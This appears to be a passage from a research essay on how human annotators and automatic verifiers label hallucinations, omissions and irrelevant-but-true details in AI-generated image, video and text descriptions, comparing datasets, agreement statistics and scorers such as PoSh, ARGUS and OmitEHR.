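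But this is only a reason not to use references to find saliency errors. Such errors may still exist, and readers have complained about them. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* wanted to hear about a specific item and objected to a description of the whole scene: "I don't need to know there's a table there." The table was presumably real, but the participant had to hear about it and filter it out.

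Rewarding every true detail also encourages padding. *Painting with Words* (2025) warns that some scoring methods may encourage models to add "irrelevant but correct information". One such method measures the proportion of statements that are correct, so a model can raise its score with a few safe remarks about the tiles. The paper proposes combining that proportion with a count of valid statements, to reward comprehensiveness. A count alone has the same weakness, because each valid statement about a tile increases it.

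Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, partly address this problem by separating length from specificity, which they define as how well a description picks out its image from a set of alternatives. They found that people prefer more specific descriptions regardless of length, so a text can include welcome detail without being longer. But a specific detail isn't necessarily important. Among photos of kitchen fires, "blue tiles" might identify one photo better than "a pan is on fire", but it wouldn't help someone standing in that kitchen.

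Even instructions to cover everything tend to include some ranking by importance. *VCap* (2026) includes a scoring prompt that requires coverage of "all objects in detail", but also more attention to the main subjects and actions than to "background minutiae". An evaluator following both instructions would have to count an unmentioned drawer handle as an omission but give it little attention.

Much of the dispute depends on who asked for the detail. Mentioning the tiles is not an error if the reader asked for a full description, or if the text will serve as training data or a searchable record. But if the reader only pointed a phone at the room, and a developer wrote "describe this image in detail" into the system, the developer's instruction doesn't make the tiles useful to the reader. Gonzalez Penuela and Arias-Russi observe that applications for blind users often default to long, comprehensive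 descriptions regardless of context, so it is probably common for the detail to come from the developer's instruction.

Evaluators who don't know the text's purpose could label the tiles "supported, not essential" without counting them as an error. Someone who needs a full record could ignore the label, and someone building a tool for emergencies could count it as a fault. Annotators would have to judge the importance of every true claim, which takes longer than checking only for false ones, but they would not have to annotate the text again if it switched between these two purposes.

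## How human annotators assign the labels

Omissions leave no words in the output to underline, so task designers have to decide where annotators should mark them. *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DOCENT, a dataset that pairs paintings, sketches and sculptures from the US National Gallery of Art with expert descriptions written for accessibility. Annotators underline mistakes in a model's description and, in the expert's description, the details that the model omitted.

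### Marking omissions in a second text

For each description, a DOCENT annotator does the following:

1. Look at the picture, then read the expert's description and the model's.
2. Read the model's description again and underline each mistake, keeping the underlined stretch as short as possible.
3. Imagine the model's description with those mistakes corrected.
4. Underline every detail in the expert's description that the corrected version still lacks.

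Twelve art history students did this for 300 descriptions by four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each description took them 18 minutes on average. All of the students were sighted. (Ananthram and colleagues needed the labels to test PoSh, an automatic scorer.)

Annotators imagine a mistake corrected before they look for omissions, so that it doesn't count twice. Suppose a painting shows a woman, and one model writes "a man" while another writes "a person". Without the imagined correction, "a man" counts as both a mistake and an omission of the woman, while "a person" counts only as an omission. A model could then improve its score by being vague. With the correction, each model has one error. The rule comes from *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021), a scoring guide for short captions that its annotators refined through long discussions. It is harder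 to follow with longer texts, because the annotator has to remember the imagined description while checking it against an expert's, which averages 251 words.

Annotators use the expert's description as the list of essential content, so they don't have to decide what matters. But they cannot mark an omission that the expert also made, and they have to count every detail the expert included as needed. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, covered only 50.1% of the experts' text. Some of what it left out must be detail that many museum visitors don't need.

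DOCENT has no label for saliency errors. Annotators check mistakes against both the picture and the expert's text, so they don't mark a detail that is true but trivial.

When the source is a text, annotators can work with it directly. *FaithBench* (2024), a dataset of summaries, has annotators underline any unsupported stretch of a summary and link it to the related passage in the source, if there is one. A second reader can then go straight to the evidence. But every link starts from words in the summary, so source passages that the summary leaves out are never linked.

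### Agreement on marks and on rankings

Kappa and alpha are hard to apply to underlined text because they need a count of the items that annotators left unmarked, and a paragraph has no fixed number of places where an error could occur. Ananthram and colleagues measure agreement on the underlining with F1, which is twice the number of matching marks divided by the total number of marks the two annotators made. They count two marks as matching if they overlap by at least half. Agreement between pairs of students was 0.61 for mistakes and 0.75 or 0.77 for omissions (the paper gives both figures).

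The students seem to agree better on omissions than on mistakes, but F1 doesn't correct for chance, and they marked far more omissions. They underlined between 50% and 64% of the expert's text as missing, depending on the model. If two people each underline a random half of the words in a text, their word-level F1 will be about 0.5, compared with about 0.05 if each underlines a random 5%. The students' agreement on omissions was 1.0 when a single shared word counted as a match, which is too high to be informative.

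Another twelve students compared pairs of descriptions of the same work instead of marking them. They judged which description had fewer mistakes, which had fewer omissions and which was better overall, on a five-point scale from "#1 much better" to "#2 much better". Each comparison took about five minutes. An art historian who writes museum descriptions repeated some of the comparisons.

| | Agreement among students (alpha) | Correlation with the expert |
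|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 0.509 | 0.727 |
| Omissions | 0.409 | 0.501 |
| Overall quality | 0.459 | 0.492 |

Here annotators agree less on omissions than on mistakes, and both alphas are well below the 0.67 threshold that Artstein and Poesio mention. Ananthram and colleagues point out that annotators have to weigh errors against each other to rank two texts. This is probably harder for omissions because there are so many of them. One description of a painting may leave out the fish in a bird's talons, while another leaves out the bird's beak and the colour of the sky.

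The expert also underlined errors in 20 of the marking tasks. Students marked 93% of the omissions that the expert marked and 65% of the mistakes. But they also marked much that the expert did not, so their F1 with the expert on omissions was only 0.475. Two habits explain most of the difference. Students marked "women" as missing if the model had written "figures", which the expert usually accepted. If a model left out a whole person, students also underlined that person's skin, halo and nose, whereas the expert marked less. The instruction to keep marks short does not specify whether a missing person with a halo is one omission or several.

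### Twenty-four tags for audio description

Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026), in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, avoided the problem of where to mark an omission by labelling whole descriptions. They studied German and Italian audio description for films, with one professional describer annotating each language. The annotator watched a clip, read three consecutive descriptions, and gave each one a rating from one to five stars and any of 24 error tags that applied. The descriptions came from a system built on GPT-4o, a system built on open Qwen models, or the film's original human-written script. The annotators did not know the source of each description, or that humans had written any of them.

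The tags cover all three kinds of content error. "Missing content" applies if a description lacks information crucial to the plot or is too vague to be useful, as in "she holds an object". "Irrelevant" applies if it includes information the viewer does not need, such as a background object that plays no part in the story. Several tags, including "wrong object" and "wrong action", cover claims that the film contradicts.

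The table gives the two tags' shares of all the errors that the annotators recorded.

| Language and writer | Irrelevant | Missing content | Errors of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, Qwen | 5.8% | 3.9% | 359 |
| German, GPT-4o | 8.5% | 4.2% | 260 |
| German, human | 3.7% | 3.7% | 27 |
| Italian, Qwen | 2.4% | 1.7% | 839 |
| Italian, GPT-4o | 3.1% | 3.9% | 613 |
| Italian, human | 5.5% | 6.6% | 91 |

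The human describers' shares in Italian look high only because they made few errors of other kinds. They produced five irrelevant descriptions, compared with GPT-4o's 19. In German, each human share represents a single description.

"Missing content" also undercounts omissions, because other tags cover some of them. "Text missing" is for on-screen writing the description leaves out, and "missing name" is for a character the description should have named. "Contextual gap" is for a missing link between descriptions, as when Paul closes a car door but nobody has mentioned him getting in. Adding these three tags raises GPT-4o's share of omissions in German from 4.2% to 14.2%. Similarly, "redundant" is for true information the viewer can already hear, such as a ringing phone. Adding it to "irrelevant" raises GPT-4o's share from 8.5% to 13.1%.

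### What the tags cost in stars

Rios and colleagues also calculated how much lower the average rating was when a tag was present. In German, it was 0.77 stars lower with "missing content", one of the smallest drops, and 1.73 stars lower with "wrong action". It was 1.56 stars lower with "contextual gap", so some omissions were associated with nearly as large a drop as a false claim.

The paper doesn't give the drop for "irrelevant", but it lists the three largest and three smallest drops among the tags common enough to analyse. The German annotator used "irrelevant" about 44 times, and it is in neither group, so its drop must lie between 0.88 and 1.56 stars. On that evidence, irrelevant detail went with a bigger drop than missing content.

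This surprising result rests on one person's ratings. The drops are plain averages, so the drop for a tag that often appears alongside worse errors partly reflects those errors. The annotator had also watched the clip. Someone who has seen the pan catch fire will not be confused by a description that omits it, but will still find a remark about the tiles tiresome. Blind viewers might consider omissions worse than irrelevant details.

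### When one person labels twice

Rios and colleagues had one annotator per language, so they could not measure agreement between people. Instead, each annotator labelled 90 descriptions twice. In German, kappa between the two passes was 0.63 for "wrong object" and 0.04 for "contextual gap". The counts behind these figures follow from the published precision and recall. The annotator used "wrong object" eleven times in the first pass and seven in the second, and six descriptions got it both times. "Contextual gap" appeared eight times in each pass, but only one description got it both times.

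Rios and colleagues report agreement (kappa) only for tags used at least 15 times, and the repeated sample contained fewer uses than that of "irrelevant" and of "missing content". The study therefore provides no evidence that even one professional applies its labels for saliency errors and omissions consistently.

The star ratings were much more consistent, with a kappa of 0.80 in German and 0.72 in Italian. Annotators can apparently rate a description as poor consistently but give different reasons for the rating on different days.

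How much of the film the annotators see also affects the labels. In Italian, "missing name" made up 13% of the errors recorded in the human descriptions. Italian speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence, and someone watching the whole film would usually know who is meant. The annotator had only a clip and a few descriptions, so Rios and colleagues suspect that some of these omissions would not have troubled a real viewer. (Annotators also recorded more omissions in CaptionBench when they read window by window.)

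Newer releases have since replaced the models that Rios and colleagues tested, so their error rates say little about current systems.

### Claims that nobody can check

In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) collected about 104,000 sentences, most of them from detailed image captions by ten models, and had annotators mark each one "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown". "Unknown" is for sentences about things too small to recognise or impossible to see, such as smells and wind. For example, an annotator cannot tell from a photo whether "the kitchen smells of coffee" is true. Saito and colleagues leave "unknown" sentences out when they calculate scores.

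*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* has the opposite rule and generally counts such claims as hallucinations. Its annotators underline unsupported words in answers to questions about images. They mark a claim that a generic tropical beach is in Thailand, but not a claim that a street is in Paris when the image shows the Eiffel Tower in the background.

The two rules give different labels to some sentences about the kitchen:

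| Sentence | With an "unknown" label | If unverifiable claims count |
|---|---|---|
| "A dog lies on the floor" (the whole floor is visible) | incorrect | hallucination |
| "The kitchen smells of coffee" | unknown, left out of the score | hallucination |
| "The person is a chef" | unknown, left out of the score | hallucination |
| "The person might be a chef" | no stated rule | hallucination |

Suppose a caption has seven correct sentences, one false one and two that nobody can check. Leaving out the last two gives an error rate of one in eight, or 12.5%. Counting them as errors gives three in ten, or 30%. Saito and colleagues leave them out, which suits their purpose of testing automatic detectors, since it would be unfair to mark a detector wrong on a sentence nobody can check. This rule is less suitable for comparing captioning models. In their data, 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences were incorrect,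 against 26.6% for an older model, ShareGPT, but adding uncheckable sentences about smells or breezes would not have raised a model's error rate.

The main text of *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* exempts hedges, but the written instructions for annotators are stricter. They tell annotators to leave the words "it looks like" unmarked but to judge the claim that follows in the usual way, so "the person might be a chef" gets the same mark as "the person is a chef". This prevents a model from avoiding error marks by hedging every sentence, but it also gives no credit for justified uncertainty.

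An unsupported phrase may not count as an error if it suits the text's purpose. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) evaluated short "highlights" that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. Annotators marked claims as "incorrect", "misleading" or "non-checkable", but phrases like "a local gem" did not count as errors, even without support in the source, because highlights are meant to be flattering.

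### Settling disputes

The simplest way to settle disagreements between annotators is by majority vote. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition to detect hallucinations, five crowd workers judged whether a reference entailed each output, and the majority decided the label. The workers were split on 29–32% of the items. A three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one, so a detector that agrees with the two-worker minority is marked wrong.

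Saito and colleagues combined voting with review by the researchers:

1. Five annotators labelled a pilot set of 100 images, and the researchers dropped those whose work was not good enough.
2. The rest labelled one to two thousand images each. The researchers checked every batch of about 200 and sent poor ones back.
3. Several annotators' labels went to a vote, with more weight for the trusted ones.
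4. If one trusted annotator or any two annotators had marked a sentence "incorrect", the researchers examined it themselves.
5. The researchers decided all the remaining ambiguous cases.

The researchers then rechecked 539 sentences and found 97% of the labels correct. This is a good result, but the same researchers had settled the disputes, so it does not show that outsiders would agree. The procedure is better at removing false alarms than at finding missed errors, because the researchers did not specially review sentences that all the annotators had passed.

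Other researchers keep annotators' disagreements in the data. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* includes all three annotators' marks for each answer, along with the share of annotators who marked each stretch of text. Schmidtová and colleagues worked with an earlier set of 120 hotel highlights, each with about 20 usable judgements, and used the percentage of people who saw a hallucination as the label.

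Annotators can also record doubt directly. *FaithBench* has three labels for underlined text: "questionable", "benign" and "unwanted". *SHAM-Bench* (2026), which combines several such datasets into one benchmark, reduces these labels to "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated". This makes the datasets easier to combine, but users of the benchmark can no longer tell doubtful cases from clear ones.

### Carelessness

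Disagreement between annotators is worth keeping only if it reflects something other than haste. Schmidtová and colleagues paid 124 crowd workers to underline errors in 496 hotel highlights. They ran three pilot studies first and offered a bonus to anyone who passed two attention checks. In one check, the highlight praised a Dubai hotel's views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed.

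Company experts then examined 60 of the underlined stretches and found that 32 contained no error. The problem was worse with long hotel descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in the source marked it as an error, although the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function.

The same thing could happen with a photo. An annotator who overlooks a small clock on the kitchen wall will mark the time given in the description as a hallucination, and they can't search a photo for the detail as they could search a text. An annotator who skims a long description may also miss its one sentence about the fire and wrongly record an omission.

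Two groups of workers marked the same highlights, and their marks overlapped little. F1 was 0.34 for the longer descriptions and 0.28 for the shorter ones, even when any overlap counted as a match, regardless of error type. More than half of the checked marks were wrong, so these figures are very weak evidence of whether careful readers would disagree. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are unsuited to tasks with long sources and potentially subjective judgements. *HotelCheckSpan* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2026) presents a later dataset as a resource for studying ambiguity and disagreement.

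### Unclear rules

Careful annotators will also disagree if the instructions allow more than one answer. In an example from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a model is asked what the black sheep is doing and answers in French that it is grazing with its head down. All three annotators labelled the error an invention, but one underlined four short phrases, another underlined two longer stretches, and the third underlined the whole answer.

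The paper measures overlap by dividing the number of characters that both annotators marked by the number that at least one marked. For the annotator who underlined four phrases and the one who underlined the whole answer, the result is 90 divided by 168, or 0.54. They would count as only about half in agreement, although they seem to agree about the photo.

The instructions give some support both to marking only part of the answer and to marking all of it. They tell annotators to avoid selecting full sentences unless absolutely necessary, but also to mark whatever someone would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct. If there is no black sheep, someone would have to delete the whole answer.

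The boundary between "invention" and "mischaracterization" is also unclear. An annotator should choose "invention" if the thing described is not in the image, and "mischaracterization" if it is there but described wrongly. In the instructions, "red bus" is an invention when no bus is visible, and calling a van a bus is a mischaracterization. If the photo shows a van and the text says "a red bus", both examples apply, and the annotator has to guess whether the model misidentified the van or made up a bus. Annotators often confused these two labels. Merging them would remove the disagreement without changing what each annotator marks as false.

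Some gaps in the rules appear only once annotation begins. In Rios and colleagues' study, 32 of the German "descriptions" were translations of foreign-language dialogue from the original script. The annotator gave them one star each because they were not audio descriptions, and the researchers removed them from the results.

### Differences of judgement

Trained annotators with clear rules still sometimes disagree. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* offers a useful comparison because the same annotators applied the same instructions to random model outputs and to answers in which people had deliberately included one mistake that a reader could discover from the image alone.

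The paper reports a version of alpha that assumes an even chance of either label, so it equals 1 minus twice the rate of disagreement. The score for whether an answer contained any hallucination was 0.41 for the random outputs, which means pairs of annotators disagreed on about 30% of them. It was 0.57 for the human-written ones, which means they disagreed on about 22%. Carelessness and unclear rules would affect both sets, so the gap suggests that real model outputs contain more borderline cases. Some of the disagreement on the human-written answers, which had planted errors, may be plain oversight.

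DOCENT has a clearer case, in which the student marks "women" as missing and the expert accepts "figures". Both have read the same words and seen the same painting, but they disagree about how much a blind visitor needs to know. Asking blind visitors would be more informative than adding a third annotator, whose vote could break the tie but would only show which view was more common among sighted art historians.

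Repeat labelling helps to identify such cases. If two annotators who disagreed label the same description again weeks later and each repeats their answer, they probably hold different standards. If one of them changes their answer, as the German describer did with most of the contextual gaps, the first label was not a settled opinion. Researchers can also write a rule for the disputed case and see whether the disagreement disappears. For example, they could tell DOCENT's annotators to count a missing person as one error, however many details about that person are also missing. A rule that "figures" is never acceptable would also produce agreement, but only by imposing the students' standard on the expert.

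## How automatic verifiers assign the labels

The students who marked up descriptions for DOCENT took 18 minutes on average over each one. PoSh, the automatic scorer that Ananthram and colleagues tested against their marks, takes about two seconds. Verifiers differ in the details, but most follow some version of these steps:

1. Split the output into claims, which may be whole sentences or smaller units.
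2. Find the evidence for each claim, such as part of the photo or a sentence in a reference.
3. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. Take a list of facts that the output should convey, and look for each one in the output.
5. Assign the labels: hallucination for an unsupported claim, omission for a missing fact and perhaps saliency error for a supported claim that is not on the list.

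The first three steps need only the output and its source, but the last two also need the list of essential facts, which someone usually has to write.

In *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics*, Chang, Tomanek and colleagues (2024) studied a chatbot that receives a list of arguments for and against something and has to present all of them without adding any. They created training examples by changing the list and keeping the answer the same. If they add an argument to the list, the answer now omits it, and if they remove one, the passage about it becomes a hallucination.

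On clear errors that the chatbot had actually made, their best detectors scored 95.3% for hallucinations and 90.5% for omissions. Each percentage is the chance that a random faulty answer gets a higher error score than a random sound one, so guessing would give 50%. On ambiguous errors, such as an argument that the answer only partly conveyed, the figures fell to 85.1% and 75.6%. Omissions were harder to detect than hallucinations, even with a complete list.

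### When a reference replaces the source

A photo doesn't come with a list of what it shows, so many verifiers use a human-written reference instead. Suppose the reference for the kitchen photo is "A pan burns and a woman reaches for a towel." The table compares the correct labels with those a verifier would assign if it had only this sentence.

| Claim or fact | Photo and full list of essential facts | Reference only |
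|---|---|---|
| A person reaches for a towel | conveyed | conveyed |
| The tiles are blue | saliency error | hallucination |
| The clock shows ten past four | saliency error | hallucination |
| A dog lies on the floor | hallucination | hallucination |
| A pan is on fire | omission | omission |
| A child stands in the doorway | omission | no label |

Precision is the share of the output's claims that have support. The photo supports three of the four claims, but the reference supports only one, so precision falls from 3/4 to 1/4 when the reference replaces the photo. Recall is the share of listed facts that the output conveys. The output conveys one of the three essential facts and one of the two facts in the reference, so recall rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when the reference is used as the list. The system invented one claim and missed two of the three essential facts, but when scored against the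 reference it seems to have invented most of its description and covered half of what mattered.

An accurate reference can only lower precision or leave it unchanged, because it contains some of what the photo shows and nothing else. Recall can rise or fall. If the writer had mentioned the pan and the child instead, recall would have been zero. The average recall across the three possible references with two of the three essential facts is 1/3, the correct value.

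*Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) found the same pattern in captions written by people. It compared the words in one person's caption with those in other people's captions of the same image. Cutting the reference captions from four to one lowered precision but left recall unchanged. So with more references, fewer true claims look false, though every reference might still omit the tiles.

The calculation also assumes that "a person" is close enough to "a woman". A text about a person does not entail that the person is a woman, so a strict verifier would count both facts in the reference as missing. DOCENT's students and its expert disagreed about a similar substitution, when a model wrote "figures" for "women".

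A verifier can compensate for an incomplete reference by also checking the image. *Painting with Words* introduces DCScore, which splits a caption into its smallest units of information, matches them to a reference, and has a vision model check whether they are correct. If the vision model judges the kitchen photo correctly, precision returns to 3/4. Recall stays at 1/2 because the list of facts still comes from the reference.

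The vision model may also repeat the captioning model's mistakes. If the captioning model mistook a rug for a dog, a similar vision model may too. Ananthram and colleagues prefer references partly because such shared mistakes could be dangerous for people who rely on the descriptions.

*Omni-Captioner* (2025) tests descriptions of video and sound with fill-in-the-blank questions. These questions can detect errors about details that the reference covers. The paper acknowledges that they cannot reliably detect wholly invented details, because a detail missing from the reference may be real.

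### Checking sentences in both directions

*ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) applies a two-way entailment check to video captions, much as Dušek and Kasner did for restaurant descriptions. GPT-4o receives a human caption and a model's caption. It labels each sentence of the model's caption as a summary, a visual description or an action, and quotes the evidence for it from the human caption. It then judges the sentence entailed, contradicted or "undetermined", meaning that the human caption doesn't settle it. For example, if the human caption mentions only a person cooking, a sentence about a woman cooking is undetermined.

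Contradictions and undetermined sentences both count as hallucinations. To find omissions, GPT-4o makes the same check with the two captions swapped.

Correct actions in the wrong order add a small penalty. Apart from actions so far out of place that they count as wrong sentences, the hallucination cost works out as:

cost = 100 × (u + 0.1 × p) / ((n − d) + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of sentences, u is the number of unsupported sentences, d is the number of correctly described actions, and p is the number of pairs of those actions in the wrong order. The omission cost uses the same formula with the captions swapped.

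The denominator is supposed to be the highest possible cost, but it leaves correctly described actions out of the sentence count. A description can therefore get the worst possible score even when one of its sentences is right. If the kitchen were a short video, with the reference above and one sentence for each of the four claims, the towel sentence would correctly describe an action and the other three would lack support, so the cost would be 100 × 3/3 = 100. If the supported sentence had described an object instead, the cost would have been 75. The omission cost would also be 100, whether or not GPT-4o accepted "a person" for "a woman".

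The cost is therefore not the percentage of sentences that are wrong, although Rawal and colleagues sometimes describe it that way. They tested 23 models, all now well behind the best systems, on 500 videos. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, 41, and an omission cost of about 60. One version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a hallucination cost of 45 but an omission cost of 85, which suggests that it avoided hallucinations by leaving things out. Across all the models, the two costs tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.65.

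In ARGUS, most models had a higher omission cost than hallucination cost, partly because the references were about twice as long as the models' captions on average. ARGUS does not measure importance, so a missing sentence about the background adds as much to the omission cost as a missing sentence about the main event.

True details missing from the human caption cause the opposite problem, because GPT-4o can label them as hallucinations. Its instructions allow some of these details. If the human caption mentions an airplane, the model being tested may call it large, and it may state that the lighting did not change. But a flower in the background that the human writer ignored can still count as a hallucination. About two-thirds of the hallucinations ARGUS recorded were undetermined rather than contradicted, so any of these could be true.

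To find out how often this happens, Rawal and colleagues showed 26 graduate students the videos along with GPT-4o's verdicts on the models' sentences. The students agreed with 91% of the verdicts. GPT-4o labelled about eight of every 100 sentences as hallucinations when the students thought they were supported, and most of these involved visual details. The reverse happened with fewer than one in 100. The students saw each verdict before giving their own, so they may have agreed too readily. They also did not check the omissions.

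Rawal and colleagues regard this bias as an advantage where the stakes are high, because a sentence that passes is very likely to be true. That is reasonable for deciding which sentences to show a blind user, but a worse basis for comparing systems. If a verifier flags 40 sentences in 100 and eight of these are false alarms, one in five of the sentences it labels as hallucinations is true. A system that correctly describes details the human writer missed will receive more of these false alarms.

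Using a different judge would not solve this problem. Four other language models ranked the captioning systems in nearly the same order as GPT-4o (correlations of at least 0.92), but they all worked from the same human captions. Most of those captions were GPT-4o drafts that people had corrected, so GPT-4o's choice of details may have influenced what counts as complete.

### Locating errors with scene graphs

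A verdict on a whole sentence does not show which part of it is wrong. PoSh uses smaller units, which it takes from scene graphs. A scene graph lists the objects in a description, their attributes and the relations between them. For "A person reaches for a blue towel", the objects are the person and the towel, "blue" is an attribute of the towel, and "reaches for" is a relation between the two. PoSh works as follows:

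1. A parser turns the output and the reference into scene graphs and merges repeated mentions of the same object.
2. For each item in the output's graph, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how clearly the reference mentions it. A low rating indicates a mistake.
3. For each item in the reference's graph, the language model rates how clearly the output mentions it. A low rating indicates an omission.
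4. The program averages the ratings into one score for mistakes and one for omissions.

The relations matter because a description can contain all the right objects and still get the scene wrong. In one painting, the figure on the right pours water over the figure in the centre, but a model's description has the central man pouring it. A program that only matched words would find a man, water and a vessel in both the reference description and the model's, whereas PoSh also checks who is pouring.

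Because each item is linked to the words it came from, PoSh can underline errors as the students did. In the kitchen example, it would underline the burning pan in the reference as an omission, and the dog, the tiles and the clock in the output as mistakes. PoSh never uses the image, so it cannot distinguish the invented dog from the real tiles.

Ananthram and colleagues compared PoSh's underlining with the students', word by word. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 for words the students marked and the F1 for words they left unmarked. PoSh scored 0.68 for omissions but only 0.58 for mistakes, a little above the score of about 0.50 for random marking. These scores are slightly inflated because they use the cut-off that worked best on the test data.

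It did better at ranking whole descriptions. The table shows the rank correlation between each scorer's results and the students' comparisons of pairs of descriptions.

| Scorer | What it uses | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoSh | reference | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| DCScore | reference and image | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | reference and image | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
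| GPT-5 | reference | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | image | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 | reference and image | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

GPT-5 judged mistakes better when it had the image, which fits the kitchen calculation. PoSh was best on omissions, probably because it checks the reference item by item while GPT-5 gives one overall score. Models newer than GPT-5 might match PoSh on omissions. The result shows that PoSh measures coverage of the expert's text well, but not that the missing details mattered to a museum visitor.

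Verifiers can also supply the reward for training a captioning model, and the weight they give each type of error then influences what the model writes. Ananthram and colleagues trained one copy of a small model with PoSh as the reward and another by ordinary fine-tuning on the experts' descriptions. In a comparison of 40 pairs of descriptions, the copy trained with PoSh left out less but made more mistakes. One scoring prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* sets the opposite priority, with the instruction "Penalize hallucination more than omission". It does not specify how much more, so the weight depends on the judge model.

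### Finding omissions without a reference

References are available for benchmarks, but not when a system is in use. A hospital that already had a doctor's summary of a patient's stay would not need an AI to write one. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses old summaries to learn what new ones should contain.

Lin and colleagues took 5,000 hospital admissions with summaries written by clinicians. GPT-5-mini compared each of the 2.9 million sentences in the patients' notes with the clinician's summary, and counted a sentence as important if the summary stated or reflected it. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict a sentence's importance from the notes alone. To check an AI-written summary, OmitEHR ranks the sentences in the new patient's notes by predicted importance. A language model then checks whether the summary covers each of the top 100, and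 any it does not cover are possible omissions.

For each of 25 AI-written summaries, two clinicians judged ten possible omissions from OmitEHR and ten from a baseline in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence.

| | OmitEHR | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Possible omissions reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 | 83 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 | 17 |
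| Admissions with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR clearly outperformed the baseline over ten suggestions, but not on the first. At least one clinician confirmed its top suggestion in 48% of admissions, compared with 52% for the baseline. The clinicians agreed only modestly on OmitEHR's suggestions (kappa = 0.43). They saw no decoys, such as facts the summary already covered, so nobody knows how readily they would have confirmed a bad suggestion.

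The figure of 24 out of 25 does not mean that OmitEHR finds 96% of omissions. It means that OmitEHR nearly always found at least one. Lin and colleagues did not measure how many it missed, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. There is some reason to think that it misses a lot. On average, the top 100 sentences included only 52% of those labelled important, and OmitEHR never checks the rest against the summary. (Notes repeat themselves, so a sentence outside the top 100 may contain a fact that another sentence covers.)

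OmitEHR made more errors about importance than about coverage. Of the 179 suggestions that at least one clinician rejected, 146 were rejected because the information was clinically unimportant and 66 because the summary already contained it, with some rejected for both reasons. The model also picks up any bias the clinicians share, because it learns to rank low whatever they usually leave out.

The model also depends little on context. A version that scored each sentence independently picked out important sentences almost as well (0.825 against 0.828, on the same type of score as Chang and colleagues used). A similar model for photos might learn that fires usually matter and tiles usually don't, but miss that the tiles matter to the occasional user who wants to match some paint.

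### Testing judges with planted errors

Another approach is to give a model the image and the text and ask it to name the errors. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works for answers to questions that blind and low-vision people might ask about a video. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite correct answers to include one or two of 12 types of failure, so the right label was known in advance. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the rewritten answers. About 95% contained the intended failure, and 7% contained an unintended one.

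Two of the 12 types resemble omissions and saliency errors. "Evidence omission" means failing to report critical visible information or to warn that something is unclear. "Redundant output" means repetitive or irrelevant content that makes the user wait for what they need.

Seven models then acted as judges. Each could name up to two failures per answer, and got credit if the planted one was among them. The best judge, GPT-5.4, succeeded 52.6% of the time, and the best open model 24.6%. Picking two of the 12 types at random would succeed 16.7% of the time, so the weakest judge, at 14.9%, did no better than guessing. When an answer contained two planted failures, GPT-5.4 named both 20.6% of the time and at least one 78.9% of the time.

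Evidence omission was among the three hardest types even for the two best judges. They had no reference to compare the answer with, so they had to infer what the video showed and which parts were critical. Some of the wrong labels may also come from overlapping definitions. If an answer fails to mention a fire, for example, the error could be an evidence omission or a "safety violation", which includes leaving out a necessary warning.

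Poor detection of omissions can distort comparisons between systems. Khedia and colleagues had people label captions that six models wrote for the same clips, and the share with an important omission ranged from 12.2% to 23.8% across models. A judge that missed half of the omissions could easily misrank the models if its miss rate varied between them.

Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. Training an open judge on 10,000 labelled examples barely helped. They also gave judges tools to detect objects and estimate distances, along with a fixed order for checking the types of failure. This raised the judges' accuracy by an average of 4.6 points but made the open judge five to nine times slower.

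They tested sensitivity to padding separately, by asking judges to choose between a correct answer and a longer version with the same meaning. Three of the five open judges chose the longer version in 52.5% to 80.3% of pairs, regardless of which answer came first. GPT-5.4 did so in only 2.9% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4.1%. The strongest judges are therefore unlikely to reward an answer for repeating itself. But the blue tiles are new information, so this test does not show whether the judges would recognise them as unnecessary.

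GPT-5.4 also preferred its own answers to the reference answers in 94.2% of pairs. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as bias, though some of the model's answers may have been better than the references. Either way, it is risky to let a model judge comparisons that include its own answers.

### Why saliency errors are the hardest to label

Current verifiers label hallucinations best, provided that they can check claims against the source. If they have only a reference, the label is reliable for claims that contradict it, but for other claims it means little more than "not mentioned". Verifiers label omissions fairly well if someone supplies the list of facts, as the experts did for DOCENT. Without a list, they can suggest omissions worth checking, but nobody has shown that they find most of them.

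None of these verifiers reliably labels saliency errors, which pass entailment checks because the details are true. A verifier with the photo accepts the blue tiles as correct, while one with only a reference cannot distinguish them from the hallucinated dog.

Checking the description against both the photo and the reference would at least separate the tiles from the dog, since the photo supports the claim about the tiles and the reference doesn't mention them. DCScore already makes both checks, though it counts such details as correct rather than as possible faults. But if the description had also mentioned the child, the child would be grouped with the tiles, because the photo supports that claim too and the reference leaves it out. Separating the child from the tiles requires a judgement about what the reader needs.

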